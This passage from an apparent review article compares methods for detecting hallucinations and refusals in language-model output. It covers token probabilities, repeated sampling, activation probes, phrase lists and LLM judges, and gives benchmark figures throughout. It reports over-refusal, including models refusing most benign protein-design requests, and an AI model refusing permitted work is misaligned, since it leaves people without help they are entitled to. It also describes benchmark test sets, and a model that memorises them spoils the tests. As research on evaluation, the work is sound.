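- 943 news articles to summarise

Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) each responded to every input, producing 17,790 responses. The models therefore made these errors without being instructed to, unlike those in HaluEval. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields marked each response independently, and a third review followed when they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. In one example, the recommended time for the best ultrasound pictures is weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy in the passage but weeks 20 to 32 in the response.

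The annotators classified each span as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. They found at least one span in 43% of the responses, from about 29% for questions to 69% for business overviews. Some marks reflect conventions. For example, if a field such as outdoor seating was empty and the model wrote that the restaurant had none, the annotators counted a hallucination, because the data elsewhere stated "no" explicitly. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) notes that the official measures are precision, recall and F1 over characters. A long span therefore counts for more than a short one.

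*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) scores every word of a RAGTruth response using 33 numbers. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word occurs in the source and how many new words came just before it. Seven come from an entailment model that compares each sentence with the first 400 words of the source. The other six come from a small language model and mostly measure how surprising the word is. A recurrent network processes the numbers in both directions, so a word's score can depend on its neighbours.

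A word's neighbours help to classify it because unsupported words come in runs. The word after an unsupported word is also unsupported 90% of the time, against 0.6% after a supported one. Logistic regression on each word separately has an AUROC of 0.730, and the recurrent network has 0.840. When Itkin shuffled the words before training and testing, the network's AUROC dropped to 0.791, so nearly half of its advantage depends on word order.

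Entailment seems to contribute little to the 0.840. The best single entailment feature has an AUROC of 0.641, and in a single training run the network scored 0.832 with the twenty text features alone and 0.845 with all 33. Some of the text features compare the response with the source, but only by matching words and phrases.

The results also depend on the unit being scored. When Itkin ranked whole responses instead of words, the AUROC was 0.795. F1 for recovering spans was only 0.394, compared with 0.589 for LettuceDetect, an encoder with 395 million parameters fine-tuned to label words. Itkin's network has 121,000 parameters and was built to rank words, which doesn't require finding where an error starts and stops. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on another dataset, PsiloQA, it scored 0.634.

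### Judges given the source

An LLM judge can replace an entailment model, and giving it the source removes the main handicap of the judges that were given only an agent's transcript. *RT4CHART* uses such a judge as its checker. On 408 relabelled RAGTruth responses, the checker had a precision of 0.845, a recall of 0.718 and an F1 of 0.776, while the best competing detector had an F1 of 0.424. On a larger relabelled set of 2,675 responses, the gap in F1 was smaller, 0.845 against 0.724. Two of the paper's authors labelled the larger set, so the labels may fit their detector's definition of an unsupported claim better than those of competing detectors. The checker's F1 for locating the unsupported text was 0.475.

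Yu and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from checking claims one at a time against short stretches of text, which multiplies the number of checks. The help-page example, with five claims and three windows, needs fifteen checks, plus five final checks against the whole page. A judge that assesses all the claims in one pass requires less computation but may do much worse. Cherif's judge, which could also draw on general knowledge, had an AUROC of 0.51 in the revised HalluScan.

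### When a tool supplies the source

Agents can often be checked without a document search, because the tools they call return data to compare with their replies. In an example from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, an agent looks up the Eiffel Tower. The tool returns construction dates of 1887 to 1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the agent reports 1950 and 500 metres. vLLM's detector, HaluGate, compares the reply with the tool's result. One model marks unsupported words, then an entailment model sorts the marked spans into contradictions, unverifiable statements and false alarms to discard. These steps, plus an initial filter for requests that need no fact-checking, typically take 76 milliseconds, compared with vLLM's figure of two to five seconds for a call to GPT-4 as a judge.

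The word-marking model has an F1 of 0.59 when used alone. It misses nearly half of the unsupported words, and about a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model can discard wrong flags, but it cannot catch errors the first model missed, because it receives only the spans that model marked. vLLM reports no F1 for the two models together.

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 48,741 examples for this kind of error. The dataset includes correct replies and four types of failure, in which the reply contradicts the tool's result, adds content that the result doesn't support, offers or claims an action that no available tool can perform, or omits something the user asked for.

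Most of the errors are artificial, but many are well suited to testing whether a detector uses the source. To create a contradiction, Ivanov and colleagues often changed the tool's result and left the reply as it was. The same sentence can then be right in one example and wrong in another, so a detector can't tell which from the wording alone. They also removed two accidental clues. In the first version, 99% of the replies that offered an impossible action ended with a question beginning "Would you like", and some types of error could be recognised by length alone.

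The table gives F1 scores in percent. Span scores are averaged over the error types, and the average for whole responses also includes correct replies. Omissions are reported separately because they leave no words to mark.

| Detector | Training data | Spans | Whole responses | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none, prompted | 65.8 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | none, prompted | 67.8 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
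| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 44.3 | 72.0 | 12.7 |
| ModernBERT-base | ToolHACE | 65.5 | 94.6 | not applicable |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 |

A model with two billion parameters beats much larger prompted models by about 11 points on spans and almost 30 on whole responses. Part of the larger gap may come from learning the dataset's conventions, such as how to distinguish an unsupported addition from an impossible offer. When people checked 500 examples, most of their disagreements with the labels were about such distinctions. Fine-tuned detectors can also learn how the artificial errors were made. Ivanov and colleagues collected natural errors from four small models, but they break down their main results by error type, not by origin. Training on RAGTruth helped much less than training on ToolHACE, although both tasks require comparing a reply with a source.

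### Missing, irrelevant and false sources

Many answers come with no source. If a model answers from memory, HaluGate can only attach a warning that the reply is unverified. The alternative is to search for evidence afterwards. Cherif's retrieval method finds five passages for each claim, multiplies each passage's probability of supporting the claim by its relevance, and keeps the highest product. In the revised HalluScan, the method gave nearly every answer a score of about 0.94, and its AUROC was 0.454, slightly worse than chance. This result comes from one implementation on small models, and a better search might improve on it.

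A search can also return the wrong passage. A true claim then looks unsupported, and a false one may look supported because the passage happens to contain the same words. To catch these chance matches, Jia and colleagues measure how well each name or number in the answer matches the evidence, then measure again after removing the best passage or stripping out capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. Real support should survive such changes, so they treat a large drop as a warning. A verifier trained on these measurements had an AUROC of 0.879 on answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. But removing the best passage also penalises a true claim that only one passage mentions, which must be common for obscure facts. HALT-RAG's tests do not cover wrong passages, because HaluEval always supplies a relevant source.

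If the source is wrong, a faithful answer repeats the mistake and passes the check, while an answer that corrects it gets flagged. Sources can also disagree. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) lists conflicts between the model's memory and the retrieved text, between two passages, and between different kinds of source, such as text and a structured database. Yu and colleagues reply that in many businesses the retrieved documents are the authoritative record. This is convincing for a refund policy or a bookings database, where the company can correct errors, but much less convincing for passages from the open web.

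A statement can also be true but unsupported if the source is incomplete, even when the source is accurate. If the data didn't include whether a restaurant takes credit cards, RAGTruth's annotators marked a statement that it does as a hallucination, though it may well have been true. Niu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that models often get such details wrong, partly because what they learned may be out of date. They also tagged these spans separately so that other researchers can exclude them.

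An answer can mislead even if the source supports every word of it. For example, a help page might say that customers can extend a free trial by seven days if they verify their identity. An answer that mentions the extension but not the verification would pass a check of each claim against the page. To catch the omission, a detector also has to work out from the question and the source what the answer should have included.

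## The case for using the model's own uncertainty

Many answers have no source to check, so other researchers look for signs of error in how the model produced the answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but the finished text shows only the token it chose. The word "Vienna" looks the same whether its probability was 0.95 or 0.35. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a student who senses that they don't know an answer but would never write that on the exam sheet. On this view, a detector that reads only the finished text misses useful information.

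*OpenHalDet* groups such methods by the access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only text, including repeated samples. Gray-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use activations.

### Comparing repeated samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023. It assumes that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but invents different details each time when it lacks the fact. SelfCheckGPT therefore compares each sentence of the original answer with several new answers to the same question. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the sentence, and these probabilities are averaged. *OpenHalDet* scores the whole answer by its highest sentence average.

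Suppose a model writes that a little-known composer was born in Vienna and, in a second sentence, that she studied in Prague. Five new answers all give Vienna as her birthplace, with a contradiction probability of 0.05 each. Three of them give a different place of study (0.9 each) and two give Prague (0.1 each). The sentence averages are 0.05 and 0.58, so the answer scores 0.58, and a reviewer knows to check the second sentence.

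Another version measures similarity instead of contradiction. This test is cruder because "the bridge opened in 1931" and "the bridge opened in 1937" are very similar but can't both be true.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* a year later. The method clusters a model's sampled answers to a question by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the clusters. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other according to an entailment model, so "Vienna" and "Her birthplace was Vienna" count as one answer to the question of where she was born. The entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all clusters, where *p* is the share of samples in a cluster.

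Suppose that six of ten samples name Vienna as the composer's birthplace, three name Graz and one names Linz. The entropy over these three clusters is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and would reach its maximum, ln 10 = 2.30, if all ten differed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) divides the entropy by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a confidence of 0.61 here.

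Semantic entropy is calculated for each question, so every answer to a question gets the same score. "Vienna" and "Linz" both get 0.90, though nine of the ten samples disagree with Linz and only four with Vienna. SelfCheckGPT would score them differently. The clustering rule can also exaggerate uncertainty in longer answers. "She came from Vienna and played the cello" implies "She came from Vienna", but not the reverse, so the rule puts them in different clusters although they don't conflict.

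### Token probabilities

The signals that take the least computation come from the probabilities that the model computed while writing. One score is their geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* token probabilities. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, so it is higher when the model was less certain. Another score is the lowest token probability.

If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.70, the perplexity is 1.42 and the minimum is 0.30. If the 0.30 token appears with nineteen others at 0.95, the geometric mean rises to 0.90 while the minimum stays at 0.30. Averaging can therefore hide one invented date in a long answer. The minimum avoids this problem, but it may pick out an unusual choice of words instead of a doubtful fact. Neither score can ignore differences in wording, as semantic entropy was designed to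 do.

Token probabilities require no extra text from the model, but Bouchard and Chauhan note that many commercial interfaces do not provide them. Self-evaluation, a related method, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of a "true" verdict. Verbalised confidence prompts the model for a number between 0 and 1, which any chatbot can supply.

### Probes

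To train a probe, the experimenter runs the model on questions with known answers, labels each response right or wrong, and saves the activations at a chosen layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, these are 3,584 numbers per token. The experimenter takes the numbers at the last token, or averages them over the response, and fits a classifier such as logistic regression to predict the label.

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA in 2023, using true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and inventions. The version in *OpenHalDet* feeds the last layer's activations into a small neural network. Bhatnagar and colleagues read a middle layer instead, because they think the last layers discard information about confidence that isn't needed to choose the next token. Semantic entropy probes (SEP) predict semantic entropy from a single response, so the operator draws repeated samples only for training.

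### Sixteen methods on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* ran its 16 methods on 17 datasets and four main models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response by comparing it with reference answers, and the benchmark left out "I don't know" responses. The table gives the average AUROC over all datasets for eight of the methods. MIND is another probe, which reads the last layer.

| Method | Access | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
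|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | text | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | samples | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT (similarity) | samples | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | samples and probabilities | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | probabilities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | probabilities | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
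| SAPLMA | activations | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | activations | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Probes scored highest on all four models for question answering, answers based on retrieved passages, scientific reasoning and tool calls. On mathematics, MIND led for the two Llama models, but self-evaluation and an entropy score based on sample likelihoods led for the two Qwen models. Sampling methods led on multilingual questions for the Llama models. No method reached 0.70 on summaries. Methods without trained classifiers often led on code, but one of the two code test sets had only 33 responses for Llama 3.2 3B, and MIND's confidence interval there ran from 0.45 to 0.87.

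More access to the model did not guarantee a better detector. On Llama 3.2 3B, the three access groups each averaged about 0.66, because the white-box group also includes several weak methods. The benchmark also used the test set to choose the direction of each score, so no method could fall below 0.5, which makes the weak ones look better.

The best probes, SAPLMA and MIND, may outperform the sampling and probability methods partly because they were trained on labelled responses to the same datasets, while those methods weren't. Training on labels isn't enough by itself, since another trained probe averaged about 0.6. *OpenHalDet* includes no text classifier trained on the same labels, so it doesn't show that activations contain more information about errors than text does.

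Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly, perhaps partly because of how it was implemented. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, *OpenHalDet* reports AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.69, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan obtained 0.88 with the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. They weighted sixteen responses equally, while *OpenHalDet* used five and weighted each by its likelihood. The likelihood of a long solution is a product of many probabilities, so one response can outweigh the others and bring the entropy close to zero even when the responses disagree. Bouchard and Chauhan also found that the ranking of methods changed with the dataset. The minimum token probability did very well on factual questions from Natural Questions but was near the bottom on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

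The methods differed much more in running time than in accuracy. For up to 100 examples on one data-centre GPU, perplexity took 4.5 seconds and SAPLMA 4.6, while most methods that needed five extra samples took about 435 to 455 seconds. Self-evaluation took 174 seconds. *OpenHalDet* lists SAR, a sampling method, at only 5.1 seconds, but that figure probably leaves out the time to draw the samples.

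The cost test also suggests that probes need many labels. It used at most 100 examples per dataset, about 60 of them for training, and SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the full versions of the same four datasets. Some of that difference may be chance, because the cost test had only about 20 test examples per dataset.

### The audit on small models

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on compressed models of the size developers run on phones and laptops. They gave 200 trivia questions each to Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B and drew five extra samples per question. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

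| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 [0.746, 0.908] | 0.873 [0.767, 0.965] |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | 0.723 [0.543, 0.883] | 0.856 [0.720, 0.960] |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 [0.573, 0.838] | 0.887 [0.815, 0.946] |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 [0.499, 0.859] | 0.892 [0.798, 0.964] |

The lexical baseline measures how many words the answer shares with the five samples. It needs the same samples as the other two consistency methods and avoids only the entailment model, although Mittal and Mittal describe it as requiring no sampling. Its lead on Llama is therefore not evidence against using repeated samples.

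The audit can't establish which detector is best, because Llama gave only 12 correct answers out of 200 and Qwen only 5. Moving one of Qwen's correct answers from one end of a detector's ranking to the other changes the AUROC by 0.2, while the four detectors differ by less than 0.04. On Llama, fewer than two such moves would account for the gap between 0.836 and 0.691. Chance could easily produce the near-reversal in the order of the detectors between the two models, which Mittal and Mittal emphasise.

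The accuracies are suspiciously low. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) counted 13% of answers as correct on the same trivia dataset for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model about 25 times smaller. The audit's labelling rule may have marked correct answers as wrong, which would change every AUROC in the table.

### Confident errors

All the methods that use samples or token probabilities can miss errors, because a model can be wrong without being uncertain. If a model learned a false date from its training data, it may give that date with high probability every time. Ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of 0, the same as ten identical right ones, and SelfCheckGPT finds no contradictions among them.

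*HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made even though they had the relevant knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers also came with low certainty, which causes false alarms.

If a share *c* of all errors have the same distribution of scores as correct answers, and the detector separates every other error perfectly, the AUROC is 1 − *c*/2. That gives 0.955 for a share of 9% and 0.785 for 43%. Drawing more samples would not raise these limits.

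Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that confident errors matter most, since a reader has no reason to check them. They reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no uncertainty and put responses such as "I'm not sure, but maybe Graz" in a separate category. When they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors gave higher scores to expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. A benchmark that counts both as hallucinations can therefore reward a detector for finding doubts the reader can already see. *OpenHalDet* excludes outright admissions of ignorance, but some hedged guesses may remain.

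However, Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt, which is a weaker criterion than the one in *HACK*. The three different titles for Kalai's dissertation were confident in this sense, but comparing them would have revealed the problem. So although the finding shows that detectors do worse on errors stated without hedging, repeated sampling may still reveal those errors.

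Kim and colleagues also sort confident errors by rewording the question. If the model answers any rewording correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rewordings are enough for fairly stable labels. Semantic illusions are easier to correct because the model can produce the right answer without new information.

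### Do activations reveal what the output hides?

Researchers who use probes reply that an error can be invisible in the output but detectable in the activations. Kim and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that signals from inside the model were more informative than output signals for confabulations. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared their probe with semantic entropy on three models and four sets of questions, and the probe had the higher AUROC in all twelve combinations. On Qwen2.5-7B and TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.94 and semantic entropy scored 0.78. The probe's scores come from the best layer for each combination, so they are somewhat optimistic.

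A version of the probe that receives only the question, before the model has written anything, still reached 0.87 on that test. A company could use this version to send difficult questions to a stronger model. But it estimates how likely the original model is to answer correctly, so it gives the same score to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

Roy and colleagues found the opposite when they compared probes with token probabilities on seven older or smaller models. The probabilities had the higher AUROC on all five models with at least 410 million parameters, including 0.75 against 0.67 on Qwen2.5-7B. Before the first word of the answer, their probe reached 0.63 on Qwen2.5-7B, far below the 0.87 that Bhatnagar and colleagues report for the same model and dataset. A likely reason for the gap is that Roy and colleagues had only 500 questions for training and testing combined,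 while TriviaQA contains about 99,000. They also used a simpler classifier and a stricter rule for correct answers. The choice of layer doesn't explain the gap, since both teams used the best one.

Roy and colleagues then tried to correct errors by adding the direction that separated right from wrong answers to the model's activations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a wrong answer. A probe may therefore detect something that accompanies errors without detecting their cause, although the intervention changed only one layer at one position.

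Hussain and Kantarcioglu also call their probe DRIFT. It classifies the differences between a response's activations at several layers, and it was the strongest detector in their controlled comparison of probes. Neither DRIFT is related to behavioural drift.

A probe can also learn patterns that hold only in its training data. The probe from Bhatnagar and colleagues transferred fairly well between question sets, with most AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 when it received both question and answer. By contrast, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes performed close to randomly outside their training data. Detectors with settings chosen for RAGTruth did no better than chance on Dolly. In the same study, simple linear probes often matched or beat SAPLMA.

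Few studies test whether uncertainty signals improve detection beyond what the text alone allows. *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals* (Eliseev and Maksimova, 2026) combined TF-IDF features of the prompt and answer with summaries of the token probabilities, such as their average and minimum. A random forest using these features reached an AUROC of 0.88 on about 68,000 responses from Mistral 7B. The probability features ranked above every individual word in importance.

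This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. Eliseev and Maksimova do not report an AUROC for the text features alone, and, as in Advani's boosted trees, many words that each matter little may matter a lot together. They also selected responses partly by token-probability uncertainty, keeping the most and least uncertain for each prompt. This probably made the probability features more useful than they would be on ordinary responses. Responses to the same prompt could also appear in both training and test data, which may have helped the text features.

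Some newer probes use activations from a second model instead of the original. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has this "observer" model read the response and trains a linear classifier on the observer's activations. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses a similar idea to mark individual unsupported spans. An operator can use such a detector on a model behind a commercial interface. But the observer reads only text, so its activations cannot contain any uncertainty that the original model left out of its answer. If these detectors work as well as probes on the original model, that would suggest the text is enough for detection, provided a sufficiently capable model reads it.

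## Refusals: matching phrases or judging the whole response

A model can be entirely certain and still refuse, so measures of uncertainty are little help in detecting refusals. The response usually contains all the evidence, and the main detectors use only text. Some researchers argue that models refuse in stock wording, so a detector can match responses against a list of phrases, which takes very little computation. Others argue that a refusal is a failure to do what the user asked, however the model words it, so a detector has to compare the response with the request.

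### Phrase lists

A phrase list flags a response as a refusal if it contains any of a fixed set of strings. The list from HarmBench, a 2024 safety benchmark, has 31 strings, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The output is only yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust, and a list has one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, detect refusals by matching phrases from nine categories, including apologies, descriptions of the request ("your request is harmful") and expressions of discomfort. They argue that matching is easier to reproduce than the verdict of a commercial model such as GPT-4o. They also cite a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues in which phrase matching came close to the labels of three human annotators. One of the study's two test sets was XSTest, which has 250 harmless questions that sound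 dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

Phrase lists can flag answers that aren't refusals and miss ones that are. A list containing "I cannot" would flag a recipe that says "I cannot guarantee that this will rise" but miss the refusal "Let's talk about something else". Refusal wording also varies by model. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B often wrote "I can't help with that" and Gemini 1.5 Pro "I cannot fulfill your request". A list with "I cannot" but not "I can't" would catch Gemini's phrase and miss Llama's.

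### Classifiers and judges

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, and as a refusal otherwise. The wording doesn't affect the label, so a response that begins "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" can still count as compliance, and one that begins "Sure, here is my response" can count as a refusal.

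SORRY-Bench, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics. The researchers collected more than 7,000 human labels of model responses and used them to fine-tune language models with about seven billion parameters. The resulting judge takes an instruction and a response and labels the response as compliance or refusal. They report over 80% agreement between the judge and people, comparable to GPT-4o, and one pass over the benchmark takes about ten seconds on a data-centre GPU. Since the benchmark contains only unsafe instructions, the judge needs a separate test before anyone uses it on harmless ones.

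WildGuard, which Han and colleagues released in 2024, is also a fine-tuned language model that reads the request and the response. It classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful.

A small encoder such as BERT can do the same job faster if it is trained on labelled responses, as Advani's DeBERTa was. Xie and colleagues considered BERT as a quick substitute for their larger judges. An encoder produces a graded score, so the operator can choose a threshold. But BERT accepts only 512 tokens, so it may miss a refusal that comes after several paragraphs of help.

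The two approaches can also be combined. Khorramrouz and Levy compiled each model's most common refusals, checked them by hand and used them as a filter, which classified about 72% of the responses. A language model then judged the rest, with instructions to explain its choice and pay attention to the last sentences. The filter spares the judge most of the work, but the judge cannot correct responses that the filter wrongly marks as refusals.

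### Two tests against human labels

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared WildGuard with phrase matching on responses to the 450 XSTest prompts. Three of the researchers labelled each response. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time (kappa 0.93) and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time (kappa 0.80).

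Leaving out the disputed responses makes the task easier. WildGuard's agreement with the majority vote fell to 89.5% when all 450 responses were included. These figures imply that it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 disputed responses. Joad and colleagues describe such responses as ambiguous, not as systematic errors by the classifier. But random guessing would match the majority about half the time, so WildGuard probably does lean one way. It chose "refusal" in all the disputed examples they print.

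Phrase matching has no reported majority-vote figure, but on the full set it agreed with individual annotators 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 88% to 95% for WildGuard.

Phrase lists did much worse in a second test. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins. To choose a refusal detector, they had two people label 200 of the responses. The annotators agreed on 90.5% and settled the rest by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant responses. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

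| Detector | Refusals caught (of 94) | Compliant responses flagged (of 106) | Precision | Recall | Refusal rate it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench phrase list | 53 | 4 | 93.0% | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 87.0% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 84 | 2 | 97.7% | 89.4% | 43.0% |

The phrase list flagged 57 responses, 53 of them correctly, but missed 41 refusals, mostly ones phrased indirectly. It therefore gave a refusal rate of 28.5%, while people found 47%. Checking only the flagged responses would not have revealed the missed refusals, and the list would have seemed to work well.

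GPT-4o made the fewest mistakes (12), but its estimate of the refusal rate was four points too low. The SORRY-Bench judge made 20 mistakes, yet its estimate was only three points too high because its 13 false alarms and 7 missed refusals partly cancelled out, which might not happen with a different mix of responses. Quan and colleagues chose the SORRY-Bench judge because it runs locally, whereas GPT-4o would have needed about 20,000 paid calls.

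The sample doesn't represent the full set of responses well. The SORRY-Bench judge labels half of it as refusals, but the average refusal rate over the 32 models is about 20%. The judge also wrongly flagged 12% of the compliant responses in the sample as refusals, yet ten models have a recorded refusal rate of exactly zero over all 631 requests. Its false alarms must therefore come from particular models or kinds of response. The error rates in the table are at best a rough guide to how the detectors would perform on any single model.

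### Why the results differ

The results of the two tests differ partly because they are reported with different measures. Precision of 93.0% and recall of 56.4% correspond to 77.5% agreement with people, which is the figure to compare with the 90.0% on XSTest. Quan and colleagues also kept responses on which their annotators had first disagreed, while the XSTest figure excludes them.

Differences between the two sets of responses probably explain the rest of the gap. XSTest has short, mostly everyday questions, and Joad and colleagues used one response to each. The other sample contains responses to long technical requests from 32 models made by many companies. There are more ways to turn down a design task than a simple question. A model might discuss the biology in general terms or suggest a safer project without using any phrase on the list.

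A phrase list can detect refusals very well when they follow a template. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond to biological research requests, compared a phrase classifier with a panel of three LLM judges on 150 responses. The two agreed on 97.3%, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase classifier had missed. This figure measures agreement with LLM judges rather than people. Many of the benchmark's refusals also seem to come from a few fixed templates, which are the easiest for a phrase list to catch.

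A list's recall can therefore differ a lot between models, which distorts comparisons. Suppose two models each refuse 50 of 100 requests. If the list catches 48 refusals from the model that uses stock phrases and 20 from the one that declines indirectly, the first appears to refuse more than twice as often. Comparisons between two versions of one model can be distorted in the same way.

### Between refusal and help

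Many disagreements concern responses that neither plainly refuse nor plainly comply, and researchers have different rules for them.

*SORRY-Bench* counts a warning followed by help as compliance, while Khorramrouz and Levy call it a partial refusal. In one of their examples, a model asked for an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs in technology first disowned any stereotypes and then wrote the essay. A phrase list flags such a response only if the warning contains a listed phrase.

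A sanitised answer does a milder version of the task, as when a user asks for a cruel joke about a colleague and gets a friendly one. A phrase list misses it because it contains no words of refusal, but under the *SORRY-Bench* rule it may well be a refusal. People also find these cases hard to judge. Khorramrouz and Levy had Llama 3.1 rewrite hostile texts about one group so that they targeted another, and asked two annotators whether it had succeeded. Raw agreement was 87%, but kappa was only 0.31. The annotators disagreed mainly about rewrites that changed the group and also softened the text.

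A request for clarification doesn't give the user an answer yet, but it may be the best reply to a vague question. When asked "Where should I take out my friend for dinner?", one model replied by asking what food the friend liked. WildGuard classified this as a refusal, and the annotators were divided. This matters because Joad and colleagues use WildGuard in their own experiments to count refusals of incomplete and ambiguous requests. Such requests naturally prompt clarifying questions, which are rare in the XSTest validation.

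A model may also decline one part of a request and help with the rest. When asked the XSTest question "How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?", one model said that as an AI it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information. How far it refused depends on how useful that information was, which phrase matching can't measure.

In Khorramrouz and Levy's study, two annotators sorted 500 responses into full refusals, partial refusals and compliance, and agreed on 95.8% overall. Agreement was 97% for full refusals, 79% for compliance and only 49% for partial refusals. The overall figure is high because about 86% of the responses were full refusals. The automatic labels had an F1 of 98% for full refusals but about 54% for partial refusals, where recall was only 42%.

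A binary score must count these partial refusals as either compliance or refusals. In this sample, the refusal rate is 86% if they count as compliance and about 96% if they count as refusals. The choice also affects a detector's measured performance. Suppose 100 responses consist of 50 full refusals, 20 partial refusals and 30 compliant answers, and a detector flags only the 50 full refusals. Its recall is 100% if partial refusals count as compliance and 71% if they count as refusals. A detector that scored partial refusals between full refusals and compliant answers would have a perfect AUROC either way, and the operator would only need to move the threshold. But with human agreement at 49%, even a detector that perfectly reproduced one annotator's labels would do poorly on partial refusals when tested against the other annotator's labels.

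Weidener and colleagues avoid the forced choice by using a five-level scale: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (such as answering a narrower question), direct refusal, and no usable response. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of all responses in their study. Including partial compliance and unusable responses raises the figure to 47.3%.

### Whether the refusal was right

A refusal detector should flag "I can't help with that" whether the user requested stolen card numbers or asked a question about a tax form. To judge whether the refusal was right, the evaluator also needs each request labelled as harmful or harmless. Refusing a harmful request is usually a success, while refusing a harmless one is an error, often called over-refusal. Some question-answering studies instead count every refusal as a wrong answer.

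Classifiers that look for harmful content can't replace a refusal detector. Nguyen and colleagues ran one such classifier, Llama Guard 3, on a fine-tuned Gemma model's answers to harmless XSTest questions. Their phrase list gave a refusal rate of 36.0%, while Llama Guard gave 0.0%, because an unnecessary refusal is safe text. For the original Gemma model, the list gave 0.4% and Llama Guard gave 3.2%. They suggest that the list missed refusals in unusual wording. But by their own argument Llama Guard doesn't recognise refusals, so its 3.2% is poor evidence that the list missed any.

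*RefusalBench* shows how much a refusal rate leaves out. It has 47 sets of three protein-design requests, and the requests in each set share a task but have different targets. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent each request five times to 19 models. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

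Youden's J, here the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on benign ones, measures how well refusals followed risk. A separate test used 15 requests with openly harmful intent. The table shows eight of the models, with refusal rates in percent.

| Model | All requests | Benign | Dual-use | Youden's J | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 0.04 | 100 |
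| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 100 | 0.23 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 0.67 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 0.30 | 100 |
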